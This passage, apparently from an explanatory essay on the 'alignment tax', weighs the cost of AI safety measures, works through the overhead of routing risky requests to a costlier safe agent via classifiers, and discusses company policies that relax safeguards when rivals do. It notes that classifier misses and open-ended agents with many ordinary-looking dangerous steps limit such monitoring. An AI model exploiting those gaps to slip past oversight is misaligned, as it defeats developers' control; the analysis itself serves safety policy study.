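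This model represents competition as a deadline, so customers can't switch to another developer. If one company reduced its service to improve safety while its rivals didn't, it would face the market pressure that Leike described. Gan's result is more useful for assessing an industry-wide rule.

### Whether alignment can pay for itself

Some researchers think the trade-off can disappear. *The case for a negative alignment tax* expresses hope for techniques that make AI both safer and so much more capable that every company has to adopt them. Its survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers found that about 65% disagreed that alignment and advancing capabilities were mutually exclusive goals. One of its examples is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, which the essay credits with making OpenAI's o1 better at hard problems and at resisting jailbreaks.

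Training for helpfulness fits this hope, since contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the much larger GPT-3. Refusal training fits it less well, at least in the small open reasoning models that lost accuracy. Commenters on the essay also objected that an agent takes slightly longer to consider whether a plan is ethical as well as whether it will work, and that alignment has an opportunity cost. If a company spends $1 million on alignment work that makes a model 3% more useful, when the same money spent elsewhere would have made it 5% more useful, it has given up two percentage points.

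Steven Byrnes takes the opposite view in a 2021 essay, arguing that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable (the essay is listed in the LessWrong entry on the alignment tax). For example, some testing improves a product, but beyond a certain point each extra week serves only safety and uses staff and computers that could have been building the next model. Requiring human approval also slows an agent, and an agent without internet access can do less harm but also less work.

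A safety technique can have a negative cost and still leave a company to choose between safety and usefulness. Suppose a company's current system has a usefulness of 100 and a 10% risk of a serious accident. A new technique lets the company choose between a usefulness of 110 with a 5% risk and 115 with a 9% risk. Both settings are safer and more useful than the current system, so the technique has a negative cost. But the safer setting is five points less useful than the riskier one, and a company under pressure may choose the riskier one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts that a technique can improve the whole range of choices without removing the need to choose.

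If alignment always paid for itself, regulators could publish the best techniques and leave companies to adopt them. But if companies still have to choose between settings, somebody outside the company needs to be able to check which one it uses. A low cost still helps in that case, because a company saves less by evading the rule.

### Keeping expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks

Developers can also limit the cost of an expensive safeguard by using it rarely. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a specialised agent uses 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one on 0.1% of tasks, total computing rises by 9.9% (0.1% × 99).

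This sum leaves out the work of finding those tasks. Let *h* be the share of tasks that are risky, *t* the share of risky tasks that a classifier finds, *f* the share of safe tasks that it flags by mistake, and *n* how many times as much computing the safe agent uses. If the classifier itself adds an overhead of *d*, then:

overhead = *d* + [*h* × *t* + (1 − *h*) × *f*] × (*n* − 1)

The invented service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are risky. An ordinary answer costs $0.01, one from the safe agent costs $1, and a classifier run on everything adds 1%. In the last row, a second classifier checks the flagged requests at $0.002 each. It keeps the flag on 95% of the risky requests and removes it from 95% of the safe ones.

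| How the service finds risky requests | Requests sent to the safe agent | Overhead | Risky requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly and at no cost | 1,000 | 9.9% | 0% |
| Finds 90%, flags 0.1% of safe requests | 1,899 | 19.8% | 10% |
| Finds 90%, flags 1% of safe requests | 10,890 | 108.8% | 10% |
| As above, with a second classifier | 1,355 | 14.6% | 14.5% |

Even a 1% false alarm rate more than doubles the computing bill, because the service receives 999 safe requests for every risky one. The second classifier reduces the overhead to 14.6% but misses more risky requests.

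Risky requests that the classifier misses also limit the protection. Suppose the safe agent prevents 99% of the disasters that an ordinary agent would cause. If the classifier finds 90% of risky requests, the system prevents 89.1% of disasters, and nearly all of the rest come from missed requests. Raising the classifier's detection rate from 90% to 95% would increase the share of disasters prevented by about five percentage points, while improving the safe agent from 99% to 99.9% would increase it by less than one.

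The plan is most convincing when a company knows in advance where the risk is. A bank knows which employees can move money because it gives only a few of them access to the accounts. An AI developer could similarly let only its most carefully tested agents change the code that trains new models. The plan is less convincing for an open-ended agent, whose dangerous behaviour may consist of many steps that each look ordinary.

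Leike thought a high cost could also be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. If researchers need to find a lasting solution only once, the total cost is affordable as long as humanity can raise the money. He considered a performance penalty of ten or even 100 times acceptable in some such cases. Delay would still matter, because developers might have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind.

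### Company rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have written their concern about competition into their safety policies. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without such safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause.

A rule that lets a company drop a safeguard if a rival does makes sense from the company's point of view. Suppose the safeguard prevents $3 million a day of harm that the company would have to pay for. It costs $1 million a day if rivals use it too, but $5 million if a rival drops it and attracts customers. The company therefore gains from the safeguard only while rivals also use it. If it had to commit permanently and thought a rival had a 60% chance of dropping the safeguard, the expected cost would be $3.4 million a day, and it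 wouldn't adopt the safeguard at all. With the exception, it could adopt the safeguard and provide some protection for as long as rivals did the same.

But the exception is based on the company's costs and benefits, not society's. If the safeguard prevents $20 million a day in harm to everyone, society is better off if the company keeps it, even at a cost of $5 million. The exception also allows the least careful developer to weaken protection elsewhere. If each of four rivals independently has a 10% chance of releasing a system without the safeguard in a given year, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

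The delays of 2026 are evidence that companies can adopt some costly safeguards despite competition. OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic postponed its next model, although rivals could have used the time to catch up. The companies themselves decided how long to wait and what counted as safe enough. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

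Rodriguez expects a company that pauses alone to fall further behind as AI does more of the research. Today a one-month pause gives rivals about a month's lead, but if their AI systems could do all the research, they might make several months' progress in that time. Rodriguez therefore favours rules that apply to every company. In the example above, an enforced rule would keep the cost at $1 million a day, because no rival could drop the safeguard to win customers.
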